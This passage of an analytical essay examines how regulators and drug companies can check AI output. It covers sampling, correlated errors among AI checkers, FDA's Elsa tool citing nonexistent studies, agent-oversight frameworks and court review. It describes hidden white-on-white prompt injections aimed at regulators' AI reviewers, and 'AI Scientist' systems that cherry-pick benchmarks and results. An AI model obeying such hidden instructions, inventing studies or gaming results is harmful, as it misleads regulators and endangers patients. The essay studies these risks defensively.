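The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60 per cent, as the French pathologists did with the cancers their model missed, the ceiling rises from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. The sample should therefore get the best check available, such as a laboratory test, because it represents all the output that nobody checks. Someone other than the company should draw the sample after the company has finalised its findings, as an inspector picks which finished study to trace back to the cages.

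The overall error rate can also be low when one group's is high. The drug company whose tool misjudged deviations at a packaging site could have sampled 300 classifications across 20 sites and found hardly any errors. But that is only 15 per site, and 15 correct classifications from a site rule out only error rates above about 18 per cent there.

Sampling is least reliable for catching errors that are rare and serious. If five of the 10,000 findings could lead to serious injury, a sample of 300 has only a 14 per cent chance of including even one of them. Reviewers would have to check about 4,500 findings to have a 95 per cent chance. It makes more sense to check every finding where a mistake could do serious harm and no later test would reveal it, and to sample the rest. For example, a "no liver concern" verdict belongs in the first group if it would let a company skip a study, but can go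 in the second if it is used only to choose which molecule to make next. Reviewers should also use the sample to look for findings that belong in the first group, because a dangerous finding placed in the wrong group will probably never get a proper check.

### AI checking AI

A second model can read all 10,000 findings and pass the doubtful ones to people. Suppose 500 are wrong, and the second model flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the sound ones. People then review 925 findings instead of 10,000, and 50 errors remain among the 9,075 that nobody looks at.

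Companies may hope to remove those 50 by adding another checker. If two models each miss 10 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1 per cent. But if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share that both miss is

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5 per cent

The second checker then catches fewer than half of the errors that got past the first. If the correlation arises because some errors fool every model, a third checker with the same miss rate would add almost nothing, lowering the share of errors that get past every checker from 5.5 to about 5.3 per cent.

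The evidence suggests that different models' errors are substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options to a question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

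*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that a model grading other models' work favoured those that resembled it. Both papers used mostly general knowledge and reasoning questions, and neither tested how well one model spots another's mistakes in a toxicology report. Even so, their results make it hard to justify assuming that two models make independent mistakes just because they have different brand names.

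Changing what the checking model sees probably helps more than changing its vendor. A second model that reads only the first model's summary cannot notice that the summary left out two patients, but one that starts from the patient records can. The company can measure how much the two models' misses overlap by giving both models 200 findings with known errors. If each model misses 20 and 11 of those are the same, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Like planting errors to test human reviewers, this test is reliable only to the extent that the known errors resemble real ones.

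### Checks that cost less than the work

Some results take much less work to confirm than to produce. If an agent writes code to analyse a trial, a reviewer can rerun it in minutes, which exposes invented figures and copying mistakes but not a badly chosen analysis. Mo cites an evaluation of two open-source "AI Scientist" systems, which write whole research papers. The evaluators found benchmarks chosen because they were favourable, test data that overlapped with training data, misused measures of performance, and results selected after the fact. These faults were easy to miss in the finished paper, and the evaluators needed the logs and code from the whole process to find them.

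A reviewer can learn more by running the code on data with a known answer. Shuffling the labels that show which patients got the drug removes any real effect, so a sound analysis should find a "significant" benefit in only about 5 of 100 shuffles. If it finds a benefit in 30 of them, the code is producing false benefits, whatever the agent wrote about its method.

Laboratory tests are good at confirming a short list. If an agent screens 10,000 impurities and flags 50 as likely to damage DNA, 50 Ames tests will largely settle whether it was right about them. The other 9,950 are harder to check, because testing them all would cancel the savings the model was meant to provide. If 300 of them were tested at random and none were mutagens, there could still be up to about 100 mutagens among the rest. Regulators mostly receive these harder-to-check findings of safety, since companies submit evidence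 that a product is safe.

A regulator could also keep a hidden challenge set of compounds with known but unpublished results and make companies run their models on it. Developers couldn't tune their models to it, just as the 35 research groups couldn't tune theirs to the lethal-dose data that US agencies held back. FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain evaluation datasets for medical devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

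A challenge set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Even if the regulator reports only pass or fail, a developer who may try repeatedly will eventually pass by luck. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of scoring 90 or more on 100 compounds, and a 41 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five attempts, each on a fresh set. The regulator would have to limit attempts and keep adding compounds, and each new compound needs an unpublished laboratory result. FDA holds many such results in old drug applications, though it would probably need the companies' consent to use them. The set must also resemble what companies submit, including compounds from new chemical families.

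### Ten proofs and one liver

Mathematics has the best low-effort way to check AI output. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model had produced the arguments and then rewritten them in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every logical step. The check takes a computer little time, and the person running it needs no mathematical talent.

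*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined what human reviewers had established by 27 August, less than four weeks later. It covered 18 assessments spanning all ten chapters, and no confirmed substantive error in a main result remained. The count overstates the scrutiny a little, because 18 reports don't mean 18 independent reviewers, and three chapters had only one report each.

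People still had to confirm that the statement encoded in Lean meant the same as the theorem in the paper, because Lean proves only the encoded statement. Reviewers can also make mistakes. One reported an error in a chapter on quantum games because software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The reviewer later withdrew the objection. A specialist reviewing another chapter found nothing false but asked for major revision because the written argument was too compressed to check fully.

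Later work by other mathematicians further supported OpenAI's results. One proved a stronger version of a result about the difficulty of certain computing problems, and if that proof is valid, OpenAI's weaker theorem follows from it. Another used GPT-5.6 Sol, also an OpenAI model, to help find a separate counterexample to a conjecture that OpenAI's model had refuted. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between work that is independent of the original project and work that is independent of AI. Toxicology reviewers need to make the same distinction when a second laboratory confirms a prediction using similar software.

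This audit was possible because a proof contains everything needed to judge it. Nobody can settle a liver prediction that way, because it is a claim about what happens in people's bodies. Software could prove that a program converts doses correctly or follows a statistical plan, which is useful when agents write most of the code. But the larger question is whether the program calculates the quantity that matters to patients, much like the question of whether a Lean statement matches its theorem.

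Mo gives a related example from knot theory, where neural networks found patterns that led mathematicians to new conjectures. The mathematicians then proved the conjectures, so it didn't matter that nobody could explain the networks. For a liver prediction, the nearest equivalent to a proof is an experiment, and experiments cost far more than checking a proof in Lean.

### FDA's idea of examining AI like a doctor

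FDA's device centre faces a different form of this problem, because nobody can test every question a patient might ask a medical chatbot. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper covers devices, such as software that drafts radiology reports, not evidence in drug applications. FDA says it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

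FDA would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and by the consequences of a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this resembles the model-risk framework for drugs. A device that suggests a mild cream for poison ivy would be low risk, while one that advises a patient how to adjust insulin would be high risk even though it only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive.

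FDA's model for testing devices is the way doctors qualify. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) quotes FDA as saying that clinicians "are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". They take examinations, and then others watch them practise. A device would similarly face a large set of benchmark tests and then a check under realistic conditions.

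Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten abilities that the benchmarks could cover, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to rephrased questions. For the realistic check, a company might run the device on old patient records, or in "shadow" mode, where it works on live cases but the people giving care don't see its outputs. It might also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study. Companies would test the finished device as patients will use it, not just the language model inside it.

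FDA would also allow a language model to grade the answers, provided it is as independent of the company and the model's developer as a human expert would have to be. This condition is sensible, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that a grader from another company may still accept many of the same wrong answers. A company could also have clinicians grade a random part of the test and compare their grades with the language model's.

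The comparison with doctors has a weakness. Examiners can judge a student from a few hundred questions because human skills tend to go together, and centuries of experience show roughly what a good score predicts. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, and they may answer a hard question but fail an easier one. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" partly for this reason. It wants each device tested on the particular tasks it will perform, to show where it is reliable and where it isn't, without implying that it has general competence like a person's. This would also fit how drug reviewers think about context of use.

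### Less proof before approval, more watching after it

The most contentious idea in Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) is that FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely once it is on sale. *FDA in Flux* lists the forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance.

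Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices through FDA, has lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring continues through every update and can reveal failures nobody predicted. It also says the cost of these studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics would gain from cheaper approvals, but its point about updates is good, because a vendor can change the underlying model without the device maker's knowledge.

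Monitoring finds errors only after patients have received them. Suppose a device gives a seriously wrong answer to 0.5 per cent of patients and 10,000 people use it each month. If clinicians review a random 300 outputs a month and recognise every error, they have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first month, but by the end of that month about 50 patients will have received a seriously wrong answer. Testing the device on 300 similar cases before approval would have the same chance of revealing the problem without harming anyone. But monitoring uses real patients, can continue for years and covers later versions, so it works best as an addition to a reasonable test before approval.

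It would help even less with a prediction of liver toxicity. A chest X-ray device produces thousands of outputs, and a radiologist can judge each one the same day. A company uses a toxicity prediction to make one decision about one drug, and an injury the prediction missed may appear only after months of treatment. For drug evidence, the trade makes more sense in pharmacovigilance, where software processes side-effect reports continuously and staff can check a sample each week.

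More than 500 comments arrived, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. This matters more if devices are approved with less evidence, because the clinician who relied on a device may otherwise be blamed for an uncertainty that FDA and the company had knowingly accepted.

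The Chamber supports judging risk on two scales but says companies and FDA reviewers need objective criteria and worked examples to place a device on either one. It also worries that, with sharp boundaries, a small difference in how a company describes its device would greatly change what FDA requires. Companies might then design products to fall just below a boundary.

Any new system is probably some way off. According to Mondaq's article, Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. Covington notes that formal policy could take months or years, as it did after FDA's 2019 discussion paper on earlier AI devices. There is also little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one, which FDA cleared in December 2025, but a fixed protocol underlies its conversations.

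### Checking how an agent worked

In its paper, FDA asks what extra oversight AI agents need but does not propose separate rules for them. The *VITAL* framework (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) answers this in more detail for drug companies. The researchers, from AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the trial-services company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, reviewed 113 sources and interviewed 18 specialists. They concluded that a company should test an agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final answer.

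In one of VITAL's examples, an AI system ranks hospitals for a trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past recruitment. But the handover between them omits how many patients each hospital can take now, so the final ranking is misleading. A manager who sees only the ranking has no reason to reject it. VITAL therefore counts human oversight as effective only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop the harm at the point where they step in.

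A company using VITAL first describes the agent's task and rates its risk. It then sets controls, such as limiting which databases the agent can open, and tests the agent's behaviour with repeated runs, deliberately hostile inputs and expert review of its steps. Finally, it documents the results in proportion to the risk. The risk score is

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. A depends on what the agent could do if a control failed, not just on what the company intends it to do. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency run from 1 to 1.5, and rise as actions become harder to undo or explain. The multiplier for patient impact goes up to 3. A score of 10 or more counts as high risk, 20 or more as very high, and above 35 as critical.

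The table gives VITAL's own score for an agent that analyses how common a disease is and how doctors treat it, followed by three invented cases.

| Agent | A | Reversibility | Transparency | Patient impact | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses disease rates and treatments | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 10 | High |
| Recommends liver monitoring for K-17, patient impact rated "indirect" | 6 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 11.7 | High |
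| The same agent, patient impact rated "safety-critical" | 6 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3 | 28.1 | Very high |
| Retrieves emergency dosing instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Very high |

The dosing tool's score would make it low risk, but a floor rule puts anything safety-critical in the "very high" class or above. The floor does not stop a company from moving the K-17 agent down a class just by deciding that its effect on patients is indirect. Burugupalli and colleagues call their multipliers illustrative and let each organisation adjust them, so two companies could rate the same agent differently. They acknowledge that someone still has to test whether different assessors reach the same result. Their four applications are worked examples and don't show that the framework catches more errors than a simpler review would.

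VITAL also creates more to read, since the log of an agent's steps is usually much longer than its report. Ordinary software can apply fixed rules to most of a log, checking, for example, whether the agent used only approved sources, whether the data were current, and how many times it ran the analysis before reporting a result. People would then read only what the software flags. The rules catch only failures that someone anticipated, so the company should also have an expert read a random sample of complete logs, including some that passed every rule.

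## What if the regulator itself relies on AI?

The officials who review companies' files now have AI tools too. A company's toxicologist can defer to a model when writing a safety report, and an agency's reviewer can defer to another model when reading it. If both do, the agency can base its decision on a finding that nobody has checked against the data.

### Elsa and the agent tools

On 2 June 2025, FDA launched Elsa, an assistant that runs on a large language model. According to FDA, staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols and identify the sites to inspect first. It could also summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that Elsa first ran on Anthropic's Claude and FDA later switched it to Google's Gemini.

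In December 2025 the FDA gave all employees tools for building AI agents. It expected the agents to help with pre-market reviews, checks on those reviews, inspections and monitoring products on sale. The tools are optional, as is Elsa, which more than 70 per cent of staff had tried by then.

Version 4.0 of Elsa, released on 6 May 2026, was a bigger change. FDA had merged more than 40 systems for applications and submissions into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. Staff used to upload documents to each chat, but the connection lets them query the agency's own data. They can also use Elsa to build agents, draft documents, analyse numbers and draw charts.

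This could save a lot of time. At a conference that month, FDA officials said staff had been spending about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and submissions, according to the law firm Skadden. Halving that would free a quarter of their working hours. The officials also described using AI to assess toxicity from published papers, choose low-risk factories for one-day inspections, and black out trade secrets in documents before releasing them. The blacking out was reportedly 98 per cent accurate. If that means 98 correct decisions in every 100, a release with 10,000 decisions would contain 200 mistakes. FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement letters, but the officials acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about advertising.

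The FDA says its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would cancel most of the time AI saves, so reviewers presumably check only the passages they intend to use. Those checks catch false statements but not omissions.

### Invented studies

Complaints about Elsa began within days. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, quoted some employees who found it accurate and helpful and others who said it gave wrong answers. Later that month FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa had to cite its sources when working on documents and so "can't hallucinate", meaning invent things. According to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), he then said this applied only when staff searched a document library, and that otherwise Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model.

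In July 2025 CNN reported that three FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that do not exist or misrepresent real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one of them said. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* adds that staff got wrong answers when they tested Elsa with simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children. Some of the people CNN interviewed found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries.

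FDA's spokesman replied that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate and got no answer. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, said he had "not heard those specific concerns". But The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Walsh acknowledged Elsa was no different from other large language models.

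The reports are good evidence that Elsa invented studies in its first weeks, but they don't show how often, because neither side gave an error rate. FDA has since changed both the model and the software around it. Requiring citations should have made invented studies rarer, but it does less to prevent citations of real studies that don't support the claim, which Lotz and Wenzel found to be common.

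Walsh also said in the agency's defence that several layers of people review FDA's work before it leaves the agency. Those reviews help only if some of the reviewers open the original file. Government reviewers missed this kind of error in May 2025, when a presidential commission on children's health published a report that cited at least seven nonexistent studies. Nobody has established whether the commission's staff used Elsa.

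### Who sets the rules at FDA?

Most of the people who built this system have left. Makary and Walsh left in May 2026, and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, had left by late July. In June, Mintz described Walsh's former post as "rudderless". Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA official, said in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) that it was unclear who now led or governed AI across the agency.

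In September, FDA made Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. On 30 November, the Trump administration chose Sara Brenner as acting commissioner, making her the third person to run FDA in 2026 (CBS News, *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*).

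Outsiders know only the outline of FDA's internal rules. Staff receive training and pop-up reminders to verify what Elsa produces. Access controls limit which centre can see which data, and an automated test called REN Bench compares language-model outputs with FDA datasets. Mintz wrote in December 2025 that the quality controls "remain murky", and FDA does not appear to have published REN Bench scores since.

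A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires all federal agencies, at a minimum, to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. But AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. An agency could argue that an AI-written summary is never a principal basis for a decision because a reviewer reads it first, even if the reviewer reads nothing else.

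Steven Musser, a senior FDA food official, described another limit at the May conference. An AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing the quality of the studies. Newer models can criticise a study's design when asked, so the problem probably depends partly on how staff word the question. Musser's point still matters for a reviewer who asks a short question and wants a short answer.

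FDA also has fewer staff, which gives those who remain more reason to use Elsa and less time to check its answers. Athni reports that FDA's parent department dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

### The European rules for staff

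European regulators published rules for their own staff earlier. EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) recommends that staff review every output and check more closely when an error could do more harm. It warns of automation bias, and that a model may lack the information to answer a regulator's question because so much of regulators' work concerns new active substances.

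Its most useful advice is to have the model work only from the supplied document and quote exact sentences, which a reviewer can then search for in the file. Its suggestion to ask the model to confirm its own answer is weaker, since a model that misread a table once may well misread it again. Staff should also report seriously wrong outputs, which could give an agency the error counts missing from the argument over Elsa.

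The full document recommends only that staff consider disclosing when a model wrote most of a text. The one-page version from EMA (2024) recommends that they disclose it. Both are recommendations, and each national agency decides whether to make training compulsory.

EMA's tools are more modest than Elsa. Since March 2026, its search tool, Scientific Explorer, has helped EMA and national assessors find information about earlier applications for new medicines, according to EMA's *Artificial intelligence*. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that EMA has also piloted an in-house version of ChatGPT. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* adds that a joint group of EU regulators has collected 61 uses of AI from national agencies and is developing validated prompts for them to share.

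### When AI reads what AI wrote

Companies are exploring generative AI for drafting clinical study reports, so an agency's AI will increasingly summarise text that a company's AI wrote. Staff already condense patient data into a study report, the report into a summary of all the studies, and that summary into a short overview. The agency's AI then condenses the overview. If each of these four steps keeps an important detail 95 per cent of the time, the detail has an 81 per cent chance (0.95⁴) of reaching the reviewer.

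Omissions are the errors most likely to pass both the company's AI and the agency's, for example when the company's draft leaves out two patients with raised liver enzymes. Both systems can also misread the data in the same way, since different models tend to make the same mistakes and the company and the agency may be using the same model. Errors of emphasis are harder to catch than misreadings. If a draft repeatedly calls a liver signal "mild and reversible", the agency's AI summary will probably do the same, even if one patient did not recover.

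Companies can also tailor their submissions to a regulator's AI. Skadden advises them to run submissions through AI before filing, which is a sensible way to find contradictions. But a company could also reword its overview until the AI's summary was favourable. A dishonest company could go further and hide instructions in the file, perhaps in white type on a white page. EMA's principles warn staff that text they copy into a prompt may contain such instructions. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 academic papers contained hidden notes asking AI reviewers for a positive verdict.

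Several checks do not depend on either AI's summary. FDA's statisticians can count the patients with raised liver enzymes from the patient-level data, which takes minutes and would reveal the two missing patients if the company submitted their records. Inspectors can still check the hospital's own records. The need for such checks makes the European plan for routine patient-level data more important.

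EMA has two national teams assess each new medicine, which provides a further check. The check is weaker if both teams use the same search tool and prompts. Regulators could preserve most of its value by having one team write down its concerns before opening any AI summary.

The company will correct some of the agency's mistakes. It will object as soon as FDA raises a death that Elsa invented, but it may not notice when Elsa overlooks a real one, and it has little reason to mention it.

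### What US courts demand

A company that FDA turns down can challenge the decision in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges ask, among other things, whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", but they do not redo the science.

The Supreme Court explained this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The highway safety agency had scrapped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It doubted that automatic belts would save many lives, because drivers could detach them, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A decision fails if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The agency's lawyers cannot supply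 better reasons later.

The Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in the same month. When licensing power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. The Court accepted this, partly because the Commission had openly considered the uncertainty. It said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes a prediction within its expertise, at the frontiers of science.

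Courts extend this respect to computer models, within limits. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the EPA used a general model of how gases spread through air to classify MDI, an industrial chemical, as high-risk. But MDI is a solid at ordinary outdoor temperatures. A federal appeals court found no rational relationship between the model and the chemical's known behaviour, and threw out the classification. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the same court rejected a laboratory test meant to predict what would leak from smelter waste, because measurements at a landfill had already shown the test to be wrong. In both cases, the judges were in effect enforcing an applicability domain.

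*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a different kind of deference, under which judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, but the ruling left deference on facts and policy in place. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court repeated that courts should be most deferential to an agency's scientific and predictive judgements.

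US drug law requires FDA to refuse a drug if the company has not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show that it is safe. Judges could now decide for themselves whether a model's prediction legally counts as a "test". FDA would still mainly decide the scientific question of whether a particular model predicts liver injury well enough.

### What EU courts demand

The EU treaties require EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. For medicines that the EU authorises centrally, the European Commission takes the formal decision but nearly always follows the opinion of EMA's scientific committee. A company can challenge the decision at the General Court in Luxembourg.

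In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the company contested a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU's own scientific advisers had seen no immediate risk to people. The court upheld the ban and held that politicians may depart from scientific advice only for specific reasons at a scientific level comparable with the advice. It also held that the advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. An AI summary could well be excellent, but it is hard to call it transparent if nobody has kept the prompt or the output.

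A second ruling that year, *Artegodan v Commission*, concerned slimming drugs that the Commission had taken off the market. The court said judges should look for an understandable link between the medical findings and the conclusion in the committee's opinion. An opinion that went straight from an AI summary to "unacceptable risk" would have trouble meeting that standard.

Dutch judges have been more demanding about software. In 2017 the Netherlands' highest administrative court ruled on AERIUS, a program that officials used to calculate nitrogen pollution when farms near nature reserves applied for permits. It held that the government had to publish the program's data, assumptions and design choices so that people could contest the results. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that handing over a complex formula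 is not an adequate explanation. But the right to an explanation in that case belongs to individuals under data-protection law and would not help a drug company.

### A refusal that rests on an AI summary

Suppose K-17, the invented compound with a doubtful liver prediction, has finished its trials and FDA refuses to approve it. The refusal letter cites three patients with severe liver injury. Elsa found the cases, but its summary omitted that two of the patients had viral hepatitis, which can cause the same injury.

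Most such disputes would end before reaching a judge. FDA's first refusal letter has to describe the deficiencies the agency found, so the company could reply by pointing to the hepatitis records. It could also appeal to more senior officials and ask for a hearing. In Europe, it could ask EMA's committee to re-examine its opinion. If the agency still refused, the result in court would depend mostly on what the reviewer had done with the summary.

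| What lay behind the refusal | Likely result in a US court | Likely result in an EU court |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer copied the summary and never saw the hepatitis records | FDA loses, because its explanation runs counter to the evidence | The refusal falls, because the opinion ignored relevant facts |
| The reviewer read the records and explained why hepatitis did not account for the injuries | FDA wins | The refusal stands |
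| The summary cited a nonexistent study, but the letter gave other sound reasons | FDA wins if those reasons are enough by themselves | The refusal probably stands on the same condition |
| The letter stated only that the liver risk was unacceptable | The court sends the case back for proper reasons | The court annuls the refusal for lack of reasons |

A tired employee could have made any of these mistakes, with the same results. A decision's legality depends on its reasons and evidence, so a reviewer may use AI as freely as a colleague's notes. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the responsible official has to consider the evidence. It allowed competent subordinates to sift and analyse that evidence first. Elsa does much the same job, but unlike a subordinate, it can't be relied on to explain why two patients are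 missing from a memo. Judging whether software is "competent" for this work would require tests like REN Bench, which is a good reason for FDA to publish the scores.

The company might have trouble proving how FDA used AI. When the *Morgan* litigation returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices ruled that litigants should not question an official about how he reached his decision. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2019 that agencies may usually leave internal drafts and deliberations out of the record judges see. Unless the summary leaves a trace, such as an invented study, a judge might never learn that it existed. The proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence would not help, because it applies to trials, whereas judges review an agency's decision on the agency's own record. FDA could solve much of the problem by filing the prompt and the summary with the review,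 the same kind of record it expects of companies.

FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's, but, as Skadden points out, staff who search across the systems merged under HALO could do this by accident. If Elsa had judged K-17's liver risk partly from a competitor's confidential trial, K-17's maker would have lost partly because of evidence it could not see or answer.

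### The ChatGPT grants case

No court appears to have ruled yet on a drug or chemical decision that rested on an AI summary. The nearest US case concerns humanities grants. In early April 2025, at least 1,400 people and organisations received nearly identical notices ending their federal grants, according to the plaintiffs' allegations as recounted by the Southern District of New York (2026). Members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group, had used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that they never gave ChatGPT their definition of the term.

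The plaintiffs argued that this was arbitrary because nobody had considered each grant individually. Their February filing in *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026) also accused the government of giving no reasoned explanation. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. According to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, the main grounds were that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants and that the terminations were unconstitutional. An agency that had the authority and checked each answer could still defend its use of AI. But the case shows that a judge will look closely at what officials asked a model, at least when the prompts come out in litigation. Asking a model to classify grants by an undefined term is also a basic scientific mistake, because nobody can tell whether its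 answers are right.

Courts offer much less protection if the AI's mistake favours the company. If Elsa's summary had left out three real liver injuries and FDA had approved K-17, the company would have no reason to sue, and other people often have no right to. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed doctors' challenge to FDA's decisions on the abortion pill mifepristone because those decisions had not injured them in a way that gave them the right to sue. A patient whose liver failed on K-17 would have an injury, but would usually sue the manufacturer, and only after the harm was done.
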